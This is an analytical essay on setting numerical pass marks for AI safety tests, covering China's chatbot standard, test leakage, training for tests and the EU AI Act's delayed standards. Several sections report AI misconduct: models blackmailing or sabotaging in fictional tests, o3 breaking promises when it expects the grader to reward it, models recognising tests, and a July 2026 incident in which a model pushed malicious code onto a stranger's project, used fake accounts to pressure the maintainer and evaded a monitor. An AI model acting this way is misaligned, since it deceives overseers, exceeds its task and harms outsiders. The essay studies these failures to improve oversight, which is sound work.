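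The main text contains the 90% requirement and bars a company from using a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. It sets no number for refusals. The model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. The 95% and 5% limits for refusals are in an appendix labelled "for reference", as are the sizes of the banks and samples.

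This arrangement changed twice in just over a year. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a draft for public comment, moved every figure for testing the model's answers out of the main text, and the final version moved one of them back.

| | February 2024 document | May 2024 draft | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% safe answers | Main text | Reference appendix | Main text |
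| 95% and 5% refusal limits | Main text | Reference appendix | Reference appendix |
| Sizes of banks and samples | Main text | Reference appendix | Reference appendix |
| List of 31 risks | Binding appendix | Reference appendix | Reference appendix |
| Separate 90% checks | People, keywords, classifier | People, keywords, classifier | People, software |

The 90% requirement is in the main text, but the list of risks needed to make sense of it and the method for measuring it are formally only for reference. A company could therefore ask 200 questions instead of 1,000, reach 90% and argue that it had met the main text, though an official might not accept this.

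### The part that luck plays

Suppose a chatbot would answer 90% of all possible questions of this kind safely. On random samples of 1,000 questions, its number of safe answers will vary around 900, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5. It could easily score 893 on one sample and 907 on the next. The table gives the chance of passing for models with different rates of safe answers, under the standard's pass mark and a stricter one of 916.

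| True share of safe answers | Passes with 900 or more | Passes with 916 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 53% | 5% |
| 92% | 99% | 70% |
| 93% | Over 99.9% | 96% |

The test distinguishes a model at 88% from one at 92% very well. A model right at the limit passes about half the time, and asking more questions would not change that. The second check, done by software, makes passing somewhat harder for such a model, unless the company uses the same questions and the software agrees with the people who did the first check.

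If a company scores 900, 90% is a reasonable estimate of the true rate. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%, the company needs the stricter mark of 916, because a model at exactly 90% would score that high less than 5% of the time. A regulator could also choose to protect companies instead of the public by setting the pass mark at 884. A model that truly met the 90% limit would then fail less than 5% of the time.

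All three marks are compatible with the phrase "at least 90%", so a drafter who leaves out the confidence level has not decided who bears the uncertainty. The choice matters less with a larger sample. With 10,000 questions, a score of about 90.5% would be enough for 95% confidence, but people would have to grade ten times as many answers.

These calculations assume that each question adds new information. If a company pads its question bank with 50 rewordings of the same request, the model will probably handle them all the same way, so they will reveal little more than one question would. The effective sample is then smaller than 1,000, and the result depends more on luck.

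### Trying again

The refusal tests use smaller samples, so a company that repeats them has more to gain. A model passes the test of forbidden questions if it refuses 285 of 300. One that truly refuses only 93% will do this about one time in ten. If the company may try three times with fresh questions and report the best result, the chance rises to

*1 − (1 − 0.103)³ ≈ 28%*

With ten attempts, the chance of at least one passing score is about 66%. A developer has about the same chance, without intending to cheat, if it tests a new version every week for ten weeks, changes little that affects refusals and files the first report with a passing score.

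The standard does not limit attempts or require companies to report failed ones. Banning retests would be too harsh, since a company that has fixed a fault needs a way to prove it. A better rule would allow unlimited retests but combine the results as long as the model is unchanged. After three attempts, the 93% model would need to have refused at least 855 of 900 questions, and its chance of passing would fall to about 1%.

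A regulator could also ask for stronger evidence on the first attempt. To show with 95% confidence that it refuses at least 95% of forbidden questions, a model would have to refuse 292 of 300, or about 97%.

### What an average of 90% can hide

If a risk type has 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, about 25 of them will appear in the 1,000-question test. A model that fails all of those loses only 2.5 percentage points. It could fail every question on three such types, answer everything else safely and still score about 92.5%.

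The types with 20 questions affect the score even less. The seven types of violation of other people's rights, which include endangering someone's health, defamation and invading privacy, may together account for just 140 of the 2,000 questions. A model that gave unsafe answers to all 140 could still score 93% and pass almost every time.

The company can also choose the subjects of 870 questions in the bank, because the minimums for the 31 types add up to only 17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130. If it chooses subjects on which its model never fails, the model needs to answer only 83% of the compulsory questions safely to average just over 90%.

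All unsafe answers count equally, so a paragraph copied from a novel counts as much as advice that leads someone to harm themselves. But the minimum numbers of questions act as crude weights that favour the state. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on the risk type that covers harm to national security, national interests and the national image, but only 20 about endangering a person's physical or mental health.

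The drafter could remedy this by setting a limit for each category, but that limit can't just be the overall pass mark. Suppose the tester asks 25 questions about each of the 31 types and requires 90% on each, which means at least 23 safe answers. A model that is 95% safe on every type would pass any one of them 87% of the time, but would pass all 31 only 1.5% of the time. A pass mark for every impact ratio would have caused the same problem in New York.

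A lower floor works much better. If the model needs only 20 safe answers out of 25 on each type, the same model passes all 31 types about 96% of the time, while a model that fails half the questions on any one type would almost never pass. The required overall average can stay at 90% or higher, and the floor catches failures concentrated in one type that the average would hide. For the most serious harms, a drafter could set a higher floor and ask more questions.

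### Who writes the questions and who marks them

Under the standard's reference method, the company builds the question bank and writes the guide for recognising unsafe answers, so it controls how hard the test is. "How do I overthrow the government?" is easy to handle safely, while a request hidden inside a film script is much harder. Two companies could therefore meet every numerical requirement in the standard with tests of very different difficulty.

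The marking can affect the result even more than the sample does. If the markers miss one in five unsafe answers, a model that gives safe answers 88% of the time appears to do so 90.4% of the time, and its chance of passing rises from 3% to 69%. A larger sample would make this wrong pass more likely. The software check helps if it catches what people miss, but the company may choose that software too. The standard does not specify how many people should mark each answer or what to do when they disagree.

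A shared question bank would remove some of this freedom. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes an "AI Safety Benchmark" with 400,000 Chinese prompts, which a research academy under the industry ministry developed in early 2024. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the authorities had started building a benchmark for risks that include data leaks and invented facts. If the state writes the questions, companies can no longer control how hard they are, but the state's priorities and mistakes affect every product.

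A drafter who wanted to close these gaps while keeping the 90% limit could write the criterion like this:

- An independent body writes the questions and keeps them from the company until the test.
- It draws 25 questions for each of the 31 risk types and another 225 from the whole bank.
- Two people from outside the company mark every answer, and a third settles disagreements.
- The model passes if at least 916 of the 1,000 answers are safe, including at least 20 of the 25 for each type.
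- If the company repeats the test on an unchanged model, all attempts count together.

A model that was safe in 95% of its answers on every type would pass about 96% of the time, and one at exactly 90% would pass less than 5% of the time, so the company would have to aim well above the legal limit to be confident of passing. It would also have to pay for independent markers, and it could not see the test in advance.

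### How the authorities apply it

A fixed rule suits the large number of filings. On the day the standard took effect, 611 generative AI services had completed the national procedure, according to GMT8 Press' *73 new generative AI services have been filed* (2025). By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the regulator's notice of recent filings. The increase of 634 in a year is far more than the 20 or so annual releases in the earlier example of a rule for the most advanced models. Another 955 applications that use a model already on file had registered with local offices. Foreign companies also need clearance. Tate reported in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (2026) that Apple would offer its service in China with Baidu and Alibaba.

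The notice does not show how many services failed, how often companies retook the test or how far above 90% the successful ones scored. Companies rarely publish safety results themselves. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and only nine had one by launch. Given the filing procedure, the developers may well have tested the others in private, but outsiders cannot tell which models barely passed and which passed easily.

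Officials have not always kept to the written minimums. In July 2024, Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the regulator required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, ten to 35 times that year's written minimum. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Companies therefore lost some of the legal certainty that makes a numerical requirement attractive. The larger question banks probably also made the test harder to pass by luck, but only if officials drew larger samples from them.

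Companies have started paying agencies to prepare their chatbots for the test, much as tutors prepare students for exams, according to another Wall Street Journal report summarised in TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. This coaching may improve a chatbot's score more than its general behaviour. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then testing it again. It also recommends new questions every month, which makes memorising the old ones less useful.

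The authorities also act against products after release. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that the first phase of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content. The campaign shows that the authorities are willing to intervene, but the figures do not indicate whether any of the products had passed the test. In *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the introduction to an English translation, the Georgetown University research centre CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter provisions when companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

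### Safety and censorship in one score

Some evidence suggests that Chinese rules make chatbots safer in ways that people elsewhere would recognise. Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* reproduces a Wall Street Journal passage reporting that researchers outside China who had studied both Chinese and American models saw some benefits in the Chinese approach. The Chinese chatbots often did better on certain safety measures, produced less violent and pornographic material, and were less likely to encourage self-harm. The standard can explain little of this, because it had been in force for less than two months when the report appeared in December 2025. However, the 2024 document contained the same pass marks, which may have contributed to these results.

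The same score also rewards political obedience. The newspaper report *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) describes the exam as an "ideological test" that chatbots must pass before release. *Controlling information in the age of AI* asked three chatbots, including Baidu's and Alibaba's, sensitive questions in Chinese and found that all three "strictly align with Beijing's official narratives". A chatbot that repeats the official account of a massacre may get full marks on that question while misleading the person who asked it. A published score of 94% would not show how much came from refusing to help with violence and how much from avoiding criticism of the government.

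Other governments could still borrow the design. Its sampling method and pass marks work for any list of risks, and pairing a minimum refusal rate with a maximum one is useful anywhere. The standard also gives a small company a concrete target that it can test against in a few days, unlike a legal requirement for "appropriate" accuracy.

The design works well for common harms that do limited damage each time, but poorly for harms where a single answer could be disastrous. A model that explained how to make a biological weapon in one reply out of 20 would comfortably meet a 90% limit. None of the 31 risk types mentions such weapons or malware, although a catch-all for illegal content might cover some requests. The February 2024 document required companies to pay attention to AI that could deceive humans or copy itself, and to its possible use in creating malware or biological and chemical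 weapons, but it set no metric for any of these dangers. The 2025 standard omits that passage.

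## Checking that a passing score still predicts behaviour

Chinese companies that pay agencies to coach their chatbots are responding predictably to the pass mark. Once a score decides whether a company may sell its product, the company has a reason to raise the score even if the product gets no better. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers use it for control, which is now known as *Goodhart's law*.

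Suppose a chatbot scores 88% on a safety test with a pass mark of 94%. A week of work on its general behaviour raises the score by one point, and a week of practice on questions like those in the test raises it by three. Practice lets the developer release the chatbot in two weeks instead of six, but leaves it about as unsafe as before. Without the pass mark, the developer would have had little reason to practise, and a score of 94% would have been better evidence of safety.

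A score can stop predicting behaviour because the test questions leak into the training data, the developer trains for the test, or the model recognises the test. It can also mislead because the tester's prompts, tools or effort differed from those in real use. Researchers found evidence of all four problems in 2025 and 2026.

### Leaked questions

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which often includes published tests. A model that has seen a test's questions and answers can score well by recalling them.

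*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment with four Chinese base models, which have not yet had the further training that makes a chatbot. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of this was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake, while DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%.

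When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. This correction is very harsh, because a model may be able to solve a leaked question even without having seen it. The published figures also allow a gentler comparison between the leaked questions and the rest.

| Test | Questions leaked | ERNIE's score on these | ERNIE's score on the rest |
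|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80% | 92% | 86% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85% | 99% | 97% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 96% | 100% | 100%, on only six problems |

ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it had not reproduced. The leak may have made little difference, or ERNIE may have seen the other questions too without reproducing them. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, so a regulator could not rely on them even if ERNIE is an excellent model.

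Leaks do more damage when the test itself is faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting its scores on a popular set of 500 programming tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the faulty tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions because they required a detail missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. A model that had seen the original solution could supply the detail anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned a parameter from a later version of the software. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions.

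The clearest sign that test questions have leaked into a model's training data is that the model recites one it was never given, but a model that recites nothing may still have seen the test. A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), found no detection method that was consistently reliable. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting the questions from the training data leaves behind paraphrases, discussions and partial solutions. A drafter should therefore require *held-out questions*, which an outside body writes and keeps private, rather than rely on a developer's assurance that it removed the test.

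Besides reducing legal certainty, held-out questions make scores harder to compare over time. If the model runs on the company's own servers, each test reveals the questions to the company, so the outside body has to keep replacing them. A score of 94% may then represent a different level of safety from one year to the next. Reusing some questions each year would help with comparison, but those questions would be the most likely to leak. The faults in SWE-bench Verified are also a reason to let a company that fails see and challenge the questions it got wrong, which the outside body would then have to retire.

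### Training for the test

A developer can also train a model for a test without using the test's questions, by training it on similar ones. One sign of this is a score that drops when the tester makes small changes to familiar tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results on 89 programming tasks for which researchers had changed the requirements or the starting code. The success rate of the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the changes made the tasks harder.

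Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Teaching Claude Why*. They deliberately trained Anthropic's models for a safety test that puts a model in fictional situations where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced this to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

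The researchers then trained a copy of the model on a broader set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. This copy did as well on the test and better in the audits, with about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text instead of 85 million. A developer under pressure to pass a test therefore does not always have to choose between a good score and good behaviour. However, training on cases similar to the test was the obvious approach, and Kutasov and colleagues tried it first.

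Both copies would have met a legal limit of, for example, 2%. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail during the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. The experiments used older Claude models, and Anthropic designed both the test and the audits, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

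A drafter can check that a passing score still predicts behaviour by requiring several tests of the same property, including at least one that the developer has not seen. A test of honesty might combine written questions with a simulated office job in which the model can alter records. Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail test, but later found agents altering records and hiding a code change in new simulated scenarios.

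Using several tests makes the legal result less predictable, because each one adds a chance of failing by bad luck. If the tester writes new scenarios for each product, two companies' scores are also not strictly comparable. One compromise is to base the pass mark on a published test and use an unpublished one as a check. A large gap between the two scores would lead to an investigation instead of an automatic failure, so an honest company could still predict fairly well whether it would pass.

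### Learning what the grader rewards

Training can weaken the link between score and behaviour even when nobody is training the model to pass a particular test. In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, usually a program or another model, scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developer wants, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

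*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

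| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the training run, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. The researchers also tested their method on models deliberately trained to satisfy a particular party, and the method identified the right party. But the o3 versions had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe a product on sale.

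Held-out questions do not solve this problem, because a model that can work out what a new question rewards will do well on it too, and may still behave differently where it expects no grader. To measure this tendency, a tester has to retrain copies of the model, which requires far more access than sending it questions. A law could give an independent tester that access for the most capable models. It would be hard to set a pass mark for the result, because nobody has established how large a gap is acceptable, but the result could help a regulator decide how far to trust the model's other scores.

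### Models that recognise a test

Language models can detect a test without anyone programming them to, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which engineers had to program to detect emissions tests. In its 2025 blackmail experiments, Anthropic found that its model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test.

Developers now report such findings in *system cards*, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Claude Mythos Preview considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The written reasoning may not reveal everything. Højmark and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that a monitor of the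 model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness that the model had not put into words in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

An incident in July 2026 shows how much harder this makes it to interpret a score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was checking how well Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. The model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment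 failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios built to find out whether other models would do the same.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
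| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 behaved better or had become better at recognising an alignment test. The later models seemed to have improved greatly, but they also raised the possibility of a test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. GPT-5.5's score of 0% is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model mostly cited practical obstacles. OpenAI's newer and more capable models scored 7% and 32%.

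Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and a model may attack more readily if it treats the victims as imaginary. A company could use this to explain away a bad score. But in the July incident, Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated, and they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

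Asking a model about its conduct is a poor substitute for observing it. In a replay of the incident, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every run. A test like China's, which marks answers to questions, would have recorded only what the model said.

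A drafter can require developers to report a model's score together with how often it mentioned being tested. An independent tester with access to the model's reasoning could check that figure and look for other signs that the model recognised the test, such as a change in behaviour when the scenario looks more artificial. If each tester writes its own scenarios, however, their results will be less comparable. A single national tester would avoid this problem, but every company would have to wait for it, and launch dates would be less certain.

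Of these remedies, only monitoring after release measures behaviour in real use. A law could require the provider to review a random sample of cases and compare the failure rate with the test result. If a system failed 0.5% of the time in the test but 4% of the time in use, the provider would have to explain the difference and repeat the test. This makes the law much less certain for providers, since a pass becomes provisional. The rates are also hard to compare between companies, because a hospital's patients and a game's players ask for different things.

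Monitoring can miss serious failures too. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged an attack like the one in July, because the model's mistaken reasoning made the attack look legitimate. UK AISI discovered the problem when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, according to its *Incident Report*. A monitoring rule should therefore cover what a system does as well as the reasons it gives.

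### Prompts, tools and effort

A score can mislead even if the model has never seen the test and doesn't recognise it. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much less often when it was named Claude in the scenario than when it had another name. Many companies sell a developer's model under their own brand, so a test under the original name could make their product look safer than it is. El Filali and Bedar noted that the prompt's formatting also affects scores. A model that fails only because of the formatting may still work well in the finished product.

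Effort matters most in tests of dangerous abilities. A blog's summary of AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's performance kept improving as the testers let it use more computing power, up to the largest amount they tried, 100 million tokens. A test that allowed less would have underestimated what the model could do. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, so the model might do worse against a well-protected company.

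The number of attempts can matter just as much. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is

*1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%*

If a law set a limit of 10% without specifying the number of attempts, the developer could report 5% even though a patient criminal would probably succeed. With accuracy, too many attempts are the problem, because a medical program that gets 20 in the test and one in the clinic will look better than it is. Tests of dangerous abilities should therefore allow as much effort as a serious attacker could put in, while tests of useful abilities should allow only what the customer will get.

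The easiest remedy is to require disclosure of the test conditions, including the model version, the prompts and tools, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the grading method. AISI and Anthropic both disclosed that the July test ran with internet access and without the usual safeguards, which anyone applying the results to an ordinary product needs to know. Disclosure reduces legal certainty only slightly, but it will often show that two scores are not comparable.

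A drafter could make scores comparable by prescribing the same test conditions for every product. Companies would know exactly how their products would be tested, but the prescribed format might suit some models better than others. For dangerous abilities, a safer approach would be to add a second test, in which an independent tester looks for the set-up that makes each model perform best. This would give a better idea of the danger but roughly double the cost of testing.

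### When an imperfect test is still useful

A regulator can reply that even an imperfect test catches some poor systems. Suppose 100 companies each submit a product, and 20 are unsafe. At first, 14 of the 20 unsafe products and 4 of the 80 safe ones fail the test. After companies learn to prepare for it, only 4 of the unsafe ones fail.

| | Before companies prepare | After companies prepare |
|---|---|---|
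| Unsafe products among those that pass | 6 of 82 (7%) | 16 of 92 (17%) |
| Unsafe products among those that fail | 14 of 18 (78%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

The test still keeps four unsafe products off the market. But a pass is now only slightly better evidence of safety than no test at all, since 20% of the products were unsafe before testing. Half of the companies that fail have a safe product. If the test never failed a safe product, every failure would still be good evidence of a problem, however well the other companies had prepared. The reply therefore holds only if good systems rarely fail the test, which was not true of the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

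The reply is strongest for the many ordinary products, such as the chatbots that go through China's filing procedure. Some of their developers will have made little effort on safety, and a crude exam can stop the worst products at low cost. The reply is weakest for the most capable models, which may be better at detecting tests. The systems that could do the most harm may therefore also be the most likely to pass. A failure like that of Mythos 5 is still a good reason to delay a release, but a score of 0% is not enough to approve a release if the model often suspects it is being tested.

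## Leaving the numbers to technical standards: the EU AI Act

Like China, the EU relies on technical standards to make its legal requirements testable. The AI Act gives these standards more legal force than China's standard has, because a provider that follows an officially recognised one is legally presumed to comply. But the standards are late. As of December 2026, three and a half years after the European Commission requested them, only one has legal effect, and it covers how a company organises its work rather than how well its product performs.

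### From a request to a presumption

The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985. The law states the result that a product must achieve, and specialists work out how to achieve and test it. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, and the European Commission, in its answers to common questions, describe how the method works for the AI Act:

1. Parliament and Council pass a law that states results, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy.
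2. The Commission sends the standards bodies a *standardisation request*, which names the legal requirements to cover and sets a deadline. For high-risk systems it named ten areas, among them risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.
3. JTC 21, CEN-CENELEC's joint committee on AI, writes the drafts. Its experts come from companies, universities and civil society, and they join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the text.
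4. The national bodies collect comments on each draft in a public *enquiry* and then normally hold a formal vote.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a *harmonised standard*.
6. Providers who follow the harmonised standard gain a *presumption of conformity*. An authority that thinks they have broken the Act then has to prove it.

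Following a standard is voluntary. A provider can show compliance in another way, but it then has to justify its own methods in detail.

Under the European Commission's revised request, the presumption also applies only to the legal requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". An annex to each harmonised standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act. A provider that follows a standard on logging therefore gains no protection from it if an authority questions its system's accuracy.

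### Why the method worked for lifts and machinery

The EU's Lifts Directive requires the parts that hold up a lift to ensure "an adequate level of overall safety", which is as vague as the requirements in the AI Act. The harmonised standard EN 81-20 turns this phrase into a number. In an ordinary lift that hangs from three or more steel ropes, each rope must withstand at least 12 times the greatest load it will carry. A rope that carries up to 5 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of half a tonne, must therefore withstand at least 60. An inspector can check this by dividing the rope's strength by its greatest load.

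The factor of 12 reflects a judgement about acceptable risk. A factor of 11 would be slightly cheaper and slightly less safe, and physics alone can't determine which is right. Engineers could agree on a number without much public argument because ropes behave the same way in every building, and laboratories that pull the same kind of rope until it breaks get nearly the same result. Passengers, owners and manufacturers also want much the same thing, since they all lose if a lift falls and a stronger rope costs little compared with the building.

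Machinery standards have similar advantages. They set the distance between a guard and a blade according to how far human fingers and arms can reach, which does not change from one factory to the next.

### What is different about AI

An AI system may give different answers to the same input, so two laboratories testing it cannot expect identical results. Bisconti and Galisai propose defining reproducibility as the stability of the measured property. A laboratory would first run the test under fixed settings, then vary the conditions as they would vary in real use, and report how much the score changed. Three laboratories that measured a melanoma program's recall at 94%, 95% and 96% would have reproduced the result, even if the program gave them different answers about particular moles. The standard would still have to specify the largest acceptable difference.

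A rope also stays the same after the inspection, apart from wear that engineers understand well. An AI provider may update its model every month, and the system's users may change even if the model does not. Repeating the full test after every update could cost too much, so Bisconti and Galisai want standards to separate the properties that a provider can monitor continuously from the changes that require a new assessment. The provider may also have bought its training data from someone who kept poor records of where it came from.

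The harm depends on the surrounding system, and this is the hardest difference for anyone who wants to set a number. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a program that predicts when equipment will fail. The prediction itself hurts nobody, but the danger depends on whether the operators trust it, and they may start to ignore it after too many false alarms. The same error rate can therefore be harmless in one factory and dangerous in another.

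People's interests also diverge more over AI than over lifts. An employer may be content with a cheap hiring tool that overlooks some good applicants, because it still fills the job. The overlooked applicants lose a chance at the job and may never find out. A committee of engineers can't settle that conflict by running more tests.

### Missed deadlines

The drafters started before the law was finished. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission sent its request in May 2023 and asked for the standards by April 2025. The final Act appeared in July 2024, which left JTC 21 less than ten months to match its drafts to the wording. It missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, which JTC 21 also missed.

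CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures that the two bodies' technical boards took in October 2025, aiming to have the standards by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote.

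The measures save time but somewhat reduce quality and participation. When there is no formal vote, JTC 21 addresses comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. Even if a consumer group pointed out a serious flaw in an accuracy test, providers could still gain a presumption of conformity from the flawed version until the revision appeared. CEN-CENELEC replies that the measures are exceptional and temporary, that the working groups still comment on each draft before the enquiry, and that the enquiry remains open to all.

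The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties on high-risk systems, citing late standards and late national authorities. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the duties would have started. For uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Both dates are fixed, even if the standards are still missing by then.

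### The first harmonised standard

CEN-CENELEC published EN 18286, a standard on quality management, in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert reports that the standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision to cite it. The Commission had asked for a new standard because ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for managing AI, has different goals from the Act.

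CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it says "This standard changes everything". EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a *quality management system*, meaning written procedures and responsibilities for controlling the company's own work. Such a system might specify who approves a release, how staff record test results and what happens after a complaint. New York's experience with missing and meaningless audit data shows why it is useful to specify these things. But a company can follow exemplary procedures and still approve a detector that labels a third of true crime reports as false.

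EN 18286 also gives a rough idea of how long the others will take. CEN-CENELEC was about to open the enquiry on it in October 2025, so it needed about a year to get from there to the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft on logging, went to enquiry in May 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German standards body's edition of the draft on human oversight, whose enquiry in Germany ran from August to 7 October. If each draft takes as long as EN 18286 did, the timetable looks like this:

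| Standard | Start of enquiry | Citation at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | May 2026 | Spring 2027 |
| Human oversight (prEN 18229-3) | August 2026 | Summer 2027 |
| Transparency (prEN 18229-2) | Around the turn of 2027 | Around the end of 2027 |
| Accuracy (prEN 18229-4) and robustness (prEN 18229-5) | No date in DIN's project entries | After the duties start, unless the enquiry opens almost at once |

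One standard is weak evidence for a forecast. The Commission may review later standards faster now that it has reviewed the first, but a draft that attracts many objections could take longer. A draft on accuracy is likely to attract more objections than the one on quality management did, because the choice of metric affects which products look good.

### What the drafts contain

Until 2026, prEN 18229-2 covered accuracy and robustness. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from the Luxembourg government, shows that by July the number belonged to a draft on transparency. DIN lists accuracy and robustness as separate projects, Parts 4 and 5, which began on 4 August 2026. Its entry for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a description of the new content, so a provider could order it for accuracy and robustness and receive a document on transparency.

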